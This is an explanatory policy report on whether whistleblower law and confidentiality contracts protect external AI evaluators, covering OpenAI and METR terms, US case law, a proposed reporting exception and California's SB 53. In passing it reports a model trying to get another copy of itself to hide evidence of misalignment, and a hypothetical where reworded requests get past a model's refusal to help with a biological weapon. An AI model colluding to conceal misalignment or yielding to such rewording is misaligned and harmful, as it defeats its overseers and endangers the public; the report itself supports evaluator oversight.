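# Whether whistleblower protections cover external AI evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements

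## What external evaluators do and what protection they would need

AI developers often let external evaluators, people who are not on their staff, test a model before its release. The evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or designing pathogens, and for signs that the model deceives people. Many work for an evaluation organisation, such as METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, or Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models. Before the work starts, the organisation signs a confidentiality agreement that forbids disclosure of what the evaluator learns from the developer or the model. The practice goes back to METR's first pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, which were "all under NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

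Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, but lawmakers wrote many of them for employees who report their employers. These laws may not protect an external evaluator who finds something dangerous that the developer then conceals, because the secret belongs to a company that does not employ the evaluator, and the danger may not involve a breach of any law. Protection varies between countries and between US states, and within each it depends on whom the evaluator works for, what the evaluator reports and who receives the report.

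### What evaluators see before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three forms of outside testing. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to a risk area such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. In a methodology review, outsiders check how the company did its own risk assessment. In expert probing, individual specialists try the model on tasks from their field and fill in surveys about it. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to invent biological scenarios, work through them with the model, and score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

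Those specialists used a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. Organisations that test for biological and cyber risks also get models both with and without safeguards, since safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. An evaluator may therefore have seen model behaviour that no ordinary user will see.

How much else an evaluator sees varies a lot. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. The paper found that evaluators often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less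 than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A few days of testing may leave a would-be whistleblower with a strong suspicion but no firm result.

Some evaluators now see far more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI also told it about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees got Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, according to *Anthropic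 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Developers have a case for keeping much of this private. Anthropic argues that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR agrees that developers may reasonably check evaluators' reports for leaked intellectual property. But the agreements can also give a developer power over an evaluator's conclusions. METR pointed out that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol that rested on non-public information. OpenAI did not block any, and METR changed no conclusion after the company's review. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

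Anthropic's terms are looser. EconoTimes reported that the company cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions within categories set in advance, and that it decides what falls within them. Under these terms, METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to tell readers about the removal.

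The public and private versions of a company's risk report can differ subtly. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR read, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish that disagreement, but an evaluator without the right to do so would have to stay silent, break its confidentiality agreement, or find a legally protected way to report it.

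Few people know what an external evaluator learns about an unreleased model. Under METR's confidentiality rules, only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's output, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Such rules prevent leaks, but they also mean that a developer looking for the source of a leak would have few people to suspect, so reporting anonymously gives an evaluator only limited protection.

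### Four positions in law

A self-employed tester contracts directly with the developer and is paid by it. A specialist on an expert panel may well be in this position. The tester has personally promised confidentiality, so the developer can sue if the tester breaks that promise. The developer cannot dismiss someone it never employed, but it can cancel the contract and offer no more work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identifies the coverage of contractors as a central question for whistleblower law on AI. Wider coverage may increase accountability, but developers may have to set up additional reporting channels and legal frameworks for outsiders.

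An employee of an evaluation organisation works for that organisation, not for the developer whose conduct they might report. The developer could still put indirect pressure on the employee by threatening to end the organisation's access, which might lead the organisation to dismiss the employee to save the relationship. A law that forbids employers to punish their staff might apply to the organisation in this case but not to the developer, and a law that protects only the developer's own staff would apply to neither.

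The evaluation organisation signs the confidentiality agreement and is liable under it. Whistleblower laws are mostly written for individuals. An organisation can't be dismissed, but it stands to lose access to developers' models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes the current arrangements as voluntary, so a developer can usually decline to share its next model without giving a reason. Apollo also reported working with all the frontier developers on pre-release tests. An organisation with that much business has to consider how the other developers would react if it broke confidence with one of them.

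Evaluators at government testing institutes are state employees. OpenAI works with two such institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials tend to have their own whistleblower rules and duties of secrecy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that in the United States one statute covers many federal employees, while others cover military personnel and intelligence staff. An official's employer may also be the authority to which anyone else would report.

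Refusing payment from a developer helps an evaluator stay independent, but it may weaken the evaluator's legal position. OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation, as money or as free use of its models, and some decline it. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its assessments. It is funded by donations, though it acknowledges using "significant free tokens", meaning free use of AI companies' models. Where a law defines a contractor by payment for services, an organisation that declines the developer's money could put itself and its staff outside the definition, and a court might have to decide whether free tokens count as payment. The organisation still pays its staff a salary, so the problem arises only under laws that require a paid relationship with the developer.

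### What "protection" can mean

Retaliation is harm done to someone because they made a report, such as dismissal, a cancelled contract or withdrawn access to a model. A remedy against retaliation lets the victim bring a claim afterwards, usually for reinstatement, lost pay or damages. Some US statutes offer only this claim, while others add a financial reward for the whistleblower, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

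Immunity from suit frees a person who makes a qualifying report from liability for breaking confidence. It defeats a lawsuit by the developer but does not protect the person from dismissal.

A reporting channel is the recipient to whom a report must go to be protected, such as a regulator, an attorney general or the developer itself. An evaluator may be protected for reporting facts to a regulator but not for giving the same facts to a newspaper. Some confidentiality agreements contain a reporting exception, a clause that allows reports to named authorities despite the duty of confidence. Such a clause opens a channel, but it does not necessarily require anyone to keep giving the evaluator work.

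Suppose Ben, a self-employed chemist, tests a model for a developer and sends a warning to a state regulator. The regulator accepts reports from anyone, so Ben has a channel. The developer sues him over the disclosure, but the suit fails because a statute protects people from liability when they pass confidential information to officials. The developer also cancels the rest of Ben's contract, and he has no claim because the state's ban on retaliation covers only employees. If the ban had covered contractors but the statute had not existed, Ben could have recovered the lost fees but might still have owed the developer damages for the disclosure.

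*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) recommends a safe harbour for evaluators, a rule that protects them from sanctions if they meet set conditions. It would cover legal liability, account suspension and revoked access, but would not grant blanket immunity. Developers could offer similar protection by contract before any legislature acts, and could add designated disclosure channels and a promise not to retaliate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests writing a safe harbour into the evaluation agreement, covering testing within the agreed scope and findings that evaluators report "through the agreed process".

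That last condition seriously limits the protection when a developer conceals a finding. If the agreed process ends with the developer, an evaluator who then goes to a regulator loses the safe harbour. A contract also binds only its parties, so the developer's promise not to retaliate would not stop an evaluation organisation from dismissing its own employee.

### Personal and material scope

The first obstacle for evaluators is often a whistleblower law's personal scope, meaning whom it protects. A law may cover only employees of the company that did wrong, or it may also cover contractors, volunteers and former staff.

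The material scope of a whistleblower law determines what a person may report. Some laws cover only breaches of law, or only breaches of listed laws, while broader ones also cover dangers to the public even when no one has broken a rule. The difference matters a great deal for AI because a dangerous capability is not in itself an offence. A developer does not necessarily break any law by building a model that it knows would help someone make a pathogen.

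A whistleblower law protects an evaluator only if it covers both the evaluator and the kind of concern they report. If the law is limited to breaches, an evaluator who reports a danger that breaks no law is unprotected, even if the law clearly covers them.

### The worked example: Ana's tests

Ana is a biologist at a nonprofit evaluation organisation. The nonprofit has signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer and takes no payment from it. Ana has not signed the agreement, but her employment contract requires her to respect it. She tests the developer's model before release, both with and without its safeguards. The model gives her expert-level help with a biological weapon when the safeguards are off, and when they are on it refuses at first but gives the same help after she rewords her request a few times. The nonprofit passes her results to the developer.

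The developer releases the model and publishes a report stating that outside testing found no serious risk. In the main version of the example, that false statement breaks a law that binds the developer. Ana wants to tell an authority. Her employer might dismiss her to keep its access to future models, or the developer might withdraw that access anyway. The developer might also sue the nonprofit for breach of contract and Ana for misusing its secrets.

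Ana could be mistaken about the danger. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly between external testing and release, so the developer may have repaired the safeguards since she last saw them. But whistleblower laws commonly require a reasonable belief, not proof, and Ana's test results make her belief reasonable.

| Version | Ana's position | Source of her duty of confidence | What the developer does |
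|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Employee of a nonprofit that takes no payment from the developer | Her employment contract, which passes on the nonprofit's agreement | States falsely that outside testing found no serious risk, and so breaks a law |
| Self-employed | Contractor whom the developer pays | An agreement she signed herself | The same |
| Official | Employee of a government testing institute | Her duties as a public servant | The same |
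| Lawful danger | As in the main version | As in the main version | States only that outsiders tested the model, which is true, and breaks no law |

If Ana is a contractor, she has no employer who could dismiss her, but the developer can sue her for breaking the confidentiality agreement she signed. If she is an official, she may face criminal penalties for breaking secrecy rules. In the lawful-danger version, the model is just as dangerous and Ana's job is the same, so any protection she loses is due to the law's material scope, meaning the subjects it covers.

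## What testers sign: OpenAI's published terms and their limits in court

When OpenAI described its external testing in November 2025, it attached what it called "illustrative" excerpts from its agreements with pre-release testers. Two of the excerpts refer to the tester as the "Supplier", while the third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", so they probably come from different forms, and a particular tester may have signed only some of these terms. None of the excerpts contains a reporting exception, but the full contracts may have one.

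### What counts as confidential

The supplier terms cover any information about OpenAI's business, finances, products, technology or research that the tester gets access to through the work, as well as the tester's own work product. If Ana's nonprofit had signed them, her notes, scores and conclusions would be confidential. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, and the excerpts make no exception for a lawyer. A court would be unlikely to punish an evaluator for taking legal advice, but someone who reads the contract literally might hesitate to show it to outside counsel.

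Testers may use their work in non-commercial research and academic publications if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI first approves the text in writing. OpenAI reviews these texts for confidentiality and accuracy, and has cleared reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. However, the approval requirement applies to any "publication or disclosure", which includes an email to a regulator.

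Some of the confidentiality ends when the model is released. The terms treat a model's outputs as confidential only if the model is still unreleased when the tester proposes to publish. But they treat each version and snapshot of a model separately. Ana tested two versions. The developer will never release the one without safeguards, so its outputs stay confidential. If the developer adjusted the other version before release, the snapshot she tested is still unreleased, and its outputs stay confidential too.

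Ana could repeat her test on the public model. The third excerpt lifts the duty of confidence from results that a researcher gets from a generally available version and includes in a non-commercial publication. Her paper could show that the released model helps with biological weapons, but it could not show the concealment she wants to report, which is that the developer already had her original results when it told the public that outside testing had found no serious risk.

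Under the third excerpt, the duty of confidence also ends two years after the tester receives the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. In US law a trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Details of how a company trains its models would often qualify. It's less clear that a dangerous test result would, since a rival gains little from knowing that someone else's safeguards fail. Even if it doesn't, two years is a long time to delay a warning about a model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by the following June.

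### Disclosures "required by law"

The third excerpt permits disclosures "required by law or court order". This covers only disclosures the evaluator is legally obliged to make. If an agency serves Ana with a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence with penalties for refusal, she has to comply, and the contract lets her. The exception does not cover a whistleblowing letter she sends to the same agency on her own initiative, because the law may allow or even encourage that letter but does not require it.

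The conditions on the exception also fit badly with a voluntary report. The tester must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and allow OpenAI to take part in the proceeding. These steps are routine in a lawsuit, but a tip to a regulator usually involves no proceeding, and Ana could hardly keep the tip from the developer if she had to let the developer take part.

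An evaluator might try to turn a voluntary report into a compelled one. Ana could tell an agency only that it should demand her test results, then hand them over once it did. This would work if the agency had the power to demand documents and was willing to use it based on a very vague hint. The hint would have to be vague because even the fact that her nonprofit tested the model may be confidential.

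A legal duty to report would remove the difficulty, because the exception clearly covers reports that the law requires. Some countries impose such duties on financial auditors.

### METR's rules for its own staff

Ana owes her duty of confidence to her employer, so the employer's internal rules matter to her as much as the contract behind them. METR described its own rules in February 2026. It sorts information about models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The most restricted end covers information about unreleased models, including their capabilities, the timing of the tests and the developer's name.

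The rules also require staff to base public comments about developers on public information and to avoid sweeping judgements. A METR employee may say that a company's published safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, but should not say that no company has anything close to a given capability, except in an official communication. New staff practise with mock questioning. They also learn that denying METR has access to one model can help people work out which models it does have access to.

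METR's account of the policy mentions no reporting exception, but the account is only an outline. METR wrote the policy mainly to prevent careless leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, but the same controls would also hinder an employee who decided to report. Staff must explicitly mark a document before sharing it externally, and automated monitoring looks for unauthorised access to data. Someone in Ana's position at such an organisation could probably describe her findings to an authority from memory, but would find it hard to send the test records without her employer noticing.

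### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of what an evaluator can still say when the developer removes evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked inside the company for about eleven weeks, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined the company's own figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI.

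METR published its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR could even use numbers from Anthropic's private risk report. According to Brinsa, it calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than Anthropic's "less than two".

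METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it could also tell readers whether its findings depended on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can use the table to see where evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that relies on that evidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content.

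Some redactions matter less. METR stated in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four developers, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR (2026) also reviewed a version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 that contained five passages missing from the public version.

Terms like these would help Ana's nonprofit a good deal. The developer could redact the details of the weapons test, but the nonprofit could still publish its conclusion that the model was dangerous, and readers would see that it contradicted the developer's report. But a right to publish does not determine what Ana may tell an authority in confidence. A regulator would probably want the evidence the developer had redacted, and permission to publish the rest would not allow her to send it.

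### Terms for evaluators inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders work inside the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The evaluators have published some of their terms, which are more generous than those in the 2025 excerpts.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to a statement by Apollo in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI before it publishes anything based on conversations with employees, unless it can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose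 the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction could completely hide a serious danger from the public, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

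This lets an evaluator bypass managers who might want to suppress a finding, but the committee is part of the developer's own governance. If it reads a report like Ana's and does nothing, the terms Transluce has described offer the evaluator no further step and do not mention any public authority.

Evaluators have also tried to set common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published one called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Nine months later, more than a hundred people signed the forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling for full editorial control, openness about the terms of an evaluation, and robust protection against interference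 by the company. They also called for legal protection from retaliation, according to DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), though this is a short machine-written news summary in Chinese. Such a standard binds a developer only if the developer writes it into a contract.

### Why developers ask for secrecy

Developers have real reasons for these terms, including competition. Anthropic described its redactions from the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast could want that information kept secret even if they don't care about Anthropic's profits.

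Security is another reason for confidentiality. An unreleased model is a valuable target for thieves, and an evaluator's records may show how the developer protects it or where its safeguards fail. The findings can also be dangerous. Ana discovered how to reword a request so that the model helps with a biological weapon. If she published the wording while the model was on sale, anyone could copy it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, issued in September 2026, asked for time to fix problems before findings are published.

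These are good arguments against publishing everything at once, but they are much weaker against a confidential report to an official. A regulator does not build competing models, and it can hardly act on a faulty safeguard without knowing about it. Some risk remains because agencies have leaks and the public can request government records, although the US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets. A contract could address that risk by limiting how much an evaluator sends and how they send it.

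### When a court refuses to enforce the agreement

American courts normally enforce confidentiality agreements between companies, but they may refuse when enforcement would harm the public. Many judges use the test in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of US contract law. Under this test, a judge refuses to enforce a term only if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Judges look for such policies mainly in statutes and earlier decisions. They also consider how serious any misconduct is and how directly the term is connected to it.

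*Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972), one of the older cases, concerned an outside tester. The owners of an oil well hired a surveying company to measure the well's path and made it promise to keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted and ended under a neighbour's land. The surveyors told the neighbour's side, and the owners sued them for breach of contract. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Oklahoma law and refused to enforce the promise because public policy favours the disclosure of criminal activity.

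Ana's nonprofit is in much the same position as the surveyors, because its client hired it, or at least let it in, to measure something and now wants the measurement kept quiet. The precedent fits the main version of her case fairly well, since the developer's false statement breaks a law, although a court might treat breaking a reporting rule as less serious than taking a neighbour's oil. The precedent is a poor fit for the version in which the product is dangerous but lawful. Ana would then have to persuade a judge that public policy protects warnings about such a product, probably by pointing to statutes that protect other groups who give similar warnings.

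Who receives the report also matters. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US workplace discrimination law, was investigating sexual harassment at a drug company. Astra had signed settlements with some employees that barred them from assisting the agency. The First Circuit appeals court upheld an order that stopped Astra from enforcing the ban on communicating with the agency. The court weighed Astra's interest in its settlements against the public's interest in an effective investigation, which was strong because the agency has a statutory duty to investigate such complaints. An evaluator who reports to an agency with clear authority over AI models would have a better argument than one who reports to a newspaper or to an agency only loosely connected to the subject.

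A person with a real concern can still lose in court by taking too many documents. Mary Cafasso copied nearly eleven gigabytes of files from her employer, the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government. The company countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement and won. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes California, did not decide whether to recognise a public-policy exception to such agreements. Even with an exception, Cafasso would have had to show that she reasonably needed to remove the documents for her claim, and she had copied too indiscriminately to show that. Ana would be safer sending only the few records that prove her point than the whole folder.

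These decisions give an evaluator an argument, but it's hard to predict whether it will succeed because the law differs between states and the judge's balancing depends on the facts. None of the three courts had to consider a danger that involved no violation of law.

Timing is another problem, because public policy is a defence and Ana's nonprofit would normally learn whether it had one only after it had reported and been sued. In principle the nonprofit could ask a court for a ruling in advance, but the developer would then learn that it planned to report. Astra's employees got their protection before any lawsuit against them because a federal agency already suspected the company and went to court. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, so the nonprofit could win and still face a large bill. The defence also doesn't help an evaluator who loses a job or an organisation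 that loses access. If the developer sues over trade secrets as well, a separate federal immunity may apply.

### Why unenforceable agreements still deter people

Most people who consider reporting will never reach a court. In March, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, published a study of how confidentiality agreements affect reports to the government. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) notes that some agencies have warned organisations that overly broad agreements are unenforceable where they restrict reports of wrongdoing to the government. But potential whistleblowers may not understand the laws that protect them, and may stay silent for fear of the consequences. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that sweeping agreements deter reports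 even when no court would enforce them, because the people who signed them don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

GAO relied on documents and interviews with four agencies and six knowledgeable organisations, so it can describe the deterrent but not measure how many reports it prevents. The study also concerned employees. An evaluation organisation may have better legal advice than a typical employee and may know that a clause is doubtful, but it would still have to decide whether to risk a lawsuit from a much richer company.

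One of GAO's interviewees said that whistleblowers may expect trouble at their own workplace, but that blacklisting harms them more because it keeps them out of their whole field. Ana would have particular reason to worry, because only a handful of companies build the models she is trained to test.

A tester's protection also depends on which agency receives the report. The Federal Trade Commission acts against companies that deceive the public, so it would be a natural place to report a false statement about safety testing. It offers confidentiality to people who come forward, but GAO found that it has no statutory power to protect them from retaliation. A person who later serves as a witness also risks being identified.

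A contract can put pressure on people even if it never reaches a court, as a well-known case from inside OpenAI shows. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law had offered him little protection.

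### What a workable reporting exception would contain

A clear exception in the contract would reduce this uncertainty, because an evaluator could read it before deciding. A US federal personnel statute requires something similar for federal employees, whose nondisclosure agreements must state that they do not override certain rights, including the right to report to an inspector general breaches of law or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

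Agencies have not always complied. The NRC inspector general's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the commission's agreements with federal employees fell short of the statute. In August 2026, the National Security Agency's inspector general released a similar review, *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements*. During interviews for that review, two specialists opened the briefing sheets they had signed and saw that the required language was missing (GovExec, 2026). An exception in another policy document does little to help people who look only at the document they signed.

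For AI evaluators, the exception could consist of eight clauses.

1. "Nothing in this agreement, or in any policy made under it, restricts a report that these clauses permit." This has to come first, because otherwise the developer could still rely on its right to approve every disclosure in advance.

2. "These clauses protect the evaluation organisation and everyone who works on the evaluation, paid or unpaid, both during the work and afterwards." Ana would qualify although she did not sign the agreement, and her nonprofit's refusal of payment would make no difference.

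3. "A protected person may report information that they reasonably believe shows a breach of law, a misleading public statement about safety, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not the danger breaks any law." The last part covers the lawful-danger version. "Reasonably believe" protects an evaluator who turns out to be wrong.

4. "They may report to any public authority with responsibility for law enforcement, public safety or AI, and to members of the legislature. They may show this agreement and any relevant information to a lawyer." A broad description is safer than a list of agencies, since governments are still deciding who should supervise AI. It should include foreign authorities, because a developer in California may release its model in Europe on the same day. A clause that covered only reports to the Securities and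 Exchange Commission, whose rules already forbid companies to impede them, would leave out most of what evaluators find.

5. "They need not notify the developer, ask its permission or raise the concern with it first." Many evaluators will want to go to the developer first, and often should, since it can repair the model fastest. Ana has already done so, through the results that her nonprofit handed over. A compulsory internal stage would give a developer that conceals findings time to prepare a lawsuit or end the evaluator's access.

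6. "A report may include confidential information that the authority reasonably needs in order to understand and check the concern. The person will mark hazardous details and send them by a secure route if the authority offers one." This deals with the over-copying that sank Cafasso's defence, and with the developer's legitimate worry about leaks. Ana could send her scores and a few transcripts. She would have no reason to send details of how the developer trained the model.

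7. "The developer will not sue, cancel work, withhold payment, or withdraw or refuse access because of a permitted report, and will not ask the organisation to discipline anyone for making one." The earlier clauses only permit a report, while this one forbids retaliation for it.

8. "The organisation will give its staff the same rights in their own contracts. Each protected person may enforce these clauses against the developer and the organisation." US law lets the parties to a contract give enforceable rights to someone else if they make that intention clear. Ana could then rely on the developer's promise herself, and her employer would have promised not to dismiss her.

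The eight clauses cover only reports to authorities. They give no right to go to the press or to publish hazardous detail, which may make a developer more willing to accept them. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have obtained the right to tell readers that redactions affected a conclusion. That right belongs in a separate clause on publication.

The promise about access in the seventh clause would be the hardest to enforce, because developers share their models voluntarily. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot remove the leverage that voluntary access gives developers over evaluators either. A contract could reduce the problem by promising access for a fixed period, such as two years, and by requiring a developer that cuts access after a report to prove that it had another reason. The developer could still decline to renew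 when that period ended.

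## California: SB 53 and the general whistleblower statute

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all headquartered in California, so its law will often decide what happens to an evaluator who reports a developer. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report a breach of law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the same code. These protect some employees who warn of a catastrophic danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. Drafts of SB 53 also covered outside testers, but legislators removed that coverage less than a month before the governor signed the bill.

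### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide, predicted that technical progress would bring many more models over the threshold. This section assumes that Ana's developer is a large one.

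The act protects a "covered employee", meaning one whose responsibilities include "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Illinois has since copied these clauses. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
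- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It's unclear how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading would include only staff who work on catastrophic risk. The institute expects that a court may have to decide.

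A covered employee may report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The report must go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and the institute warns that the term may not include members of Congress. These sections don't protect reports to the press.

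SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer from making or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents such a report. This goes further than a ban on retaliation. If a developer sued a covered employee for telling the Attorney General about a dangerous model, it would be enforcing a prohibited term. The statute therefore gives covered employees most of what an evaluator would have to negotiate through a reporting exception.

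The court procedure favours the employee too. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the dismissal or other harm. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from reporting, and can keep the order in force while the developer appeals. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who reported a monthly update, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Employees don't have to use this channel before going to an authority.

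### How large the danger must be

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The act counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

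- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Ana's finding fits the first item almost word for word. She would still need reasonable grounds to think that an attack using the model's help could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which is plausible for a biological weapon but might not be for every toxin. The act also excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Ana would therefore need to compare the model's answers with textbooks and published papers. The exclusion would not apply just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

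Evaluators who look for other dangers may have more trouble. For example, a tester might discover that a model can help a criminal gang shut down a hospital network. That danger may not qualify if the gang directs the model throughout, because the second item covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The institute also criticises the single-incident rule, because a model could contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate events and never meet the definition. It notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant danger to even one person.

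Under SB 53, a covered employee may warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. The risk doesn't have to involve a "rogue" model, since a model's help with a weapon is enough. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* described the law too narrowly, stating that it protects reports only after harm has occurred, except for predictions of a mass-casualty event caused by a rogue AI. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees the act covers, not what they may report.

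### The second tier: reports of a broken law

Section 1102.5 covers employees in any role. It protects reports to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, as well as testimony to a public inquiry. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of law, so believing that a model is dangerous isn't enough on its own.

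This protection became more useful for AI workers once SB 53 gave developers duties whose breach workers could report. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees who are not "covered" to report breaches under section 1102.5. For example, they could report that a developer failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or that a large developer ignored its own published safety framework.

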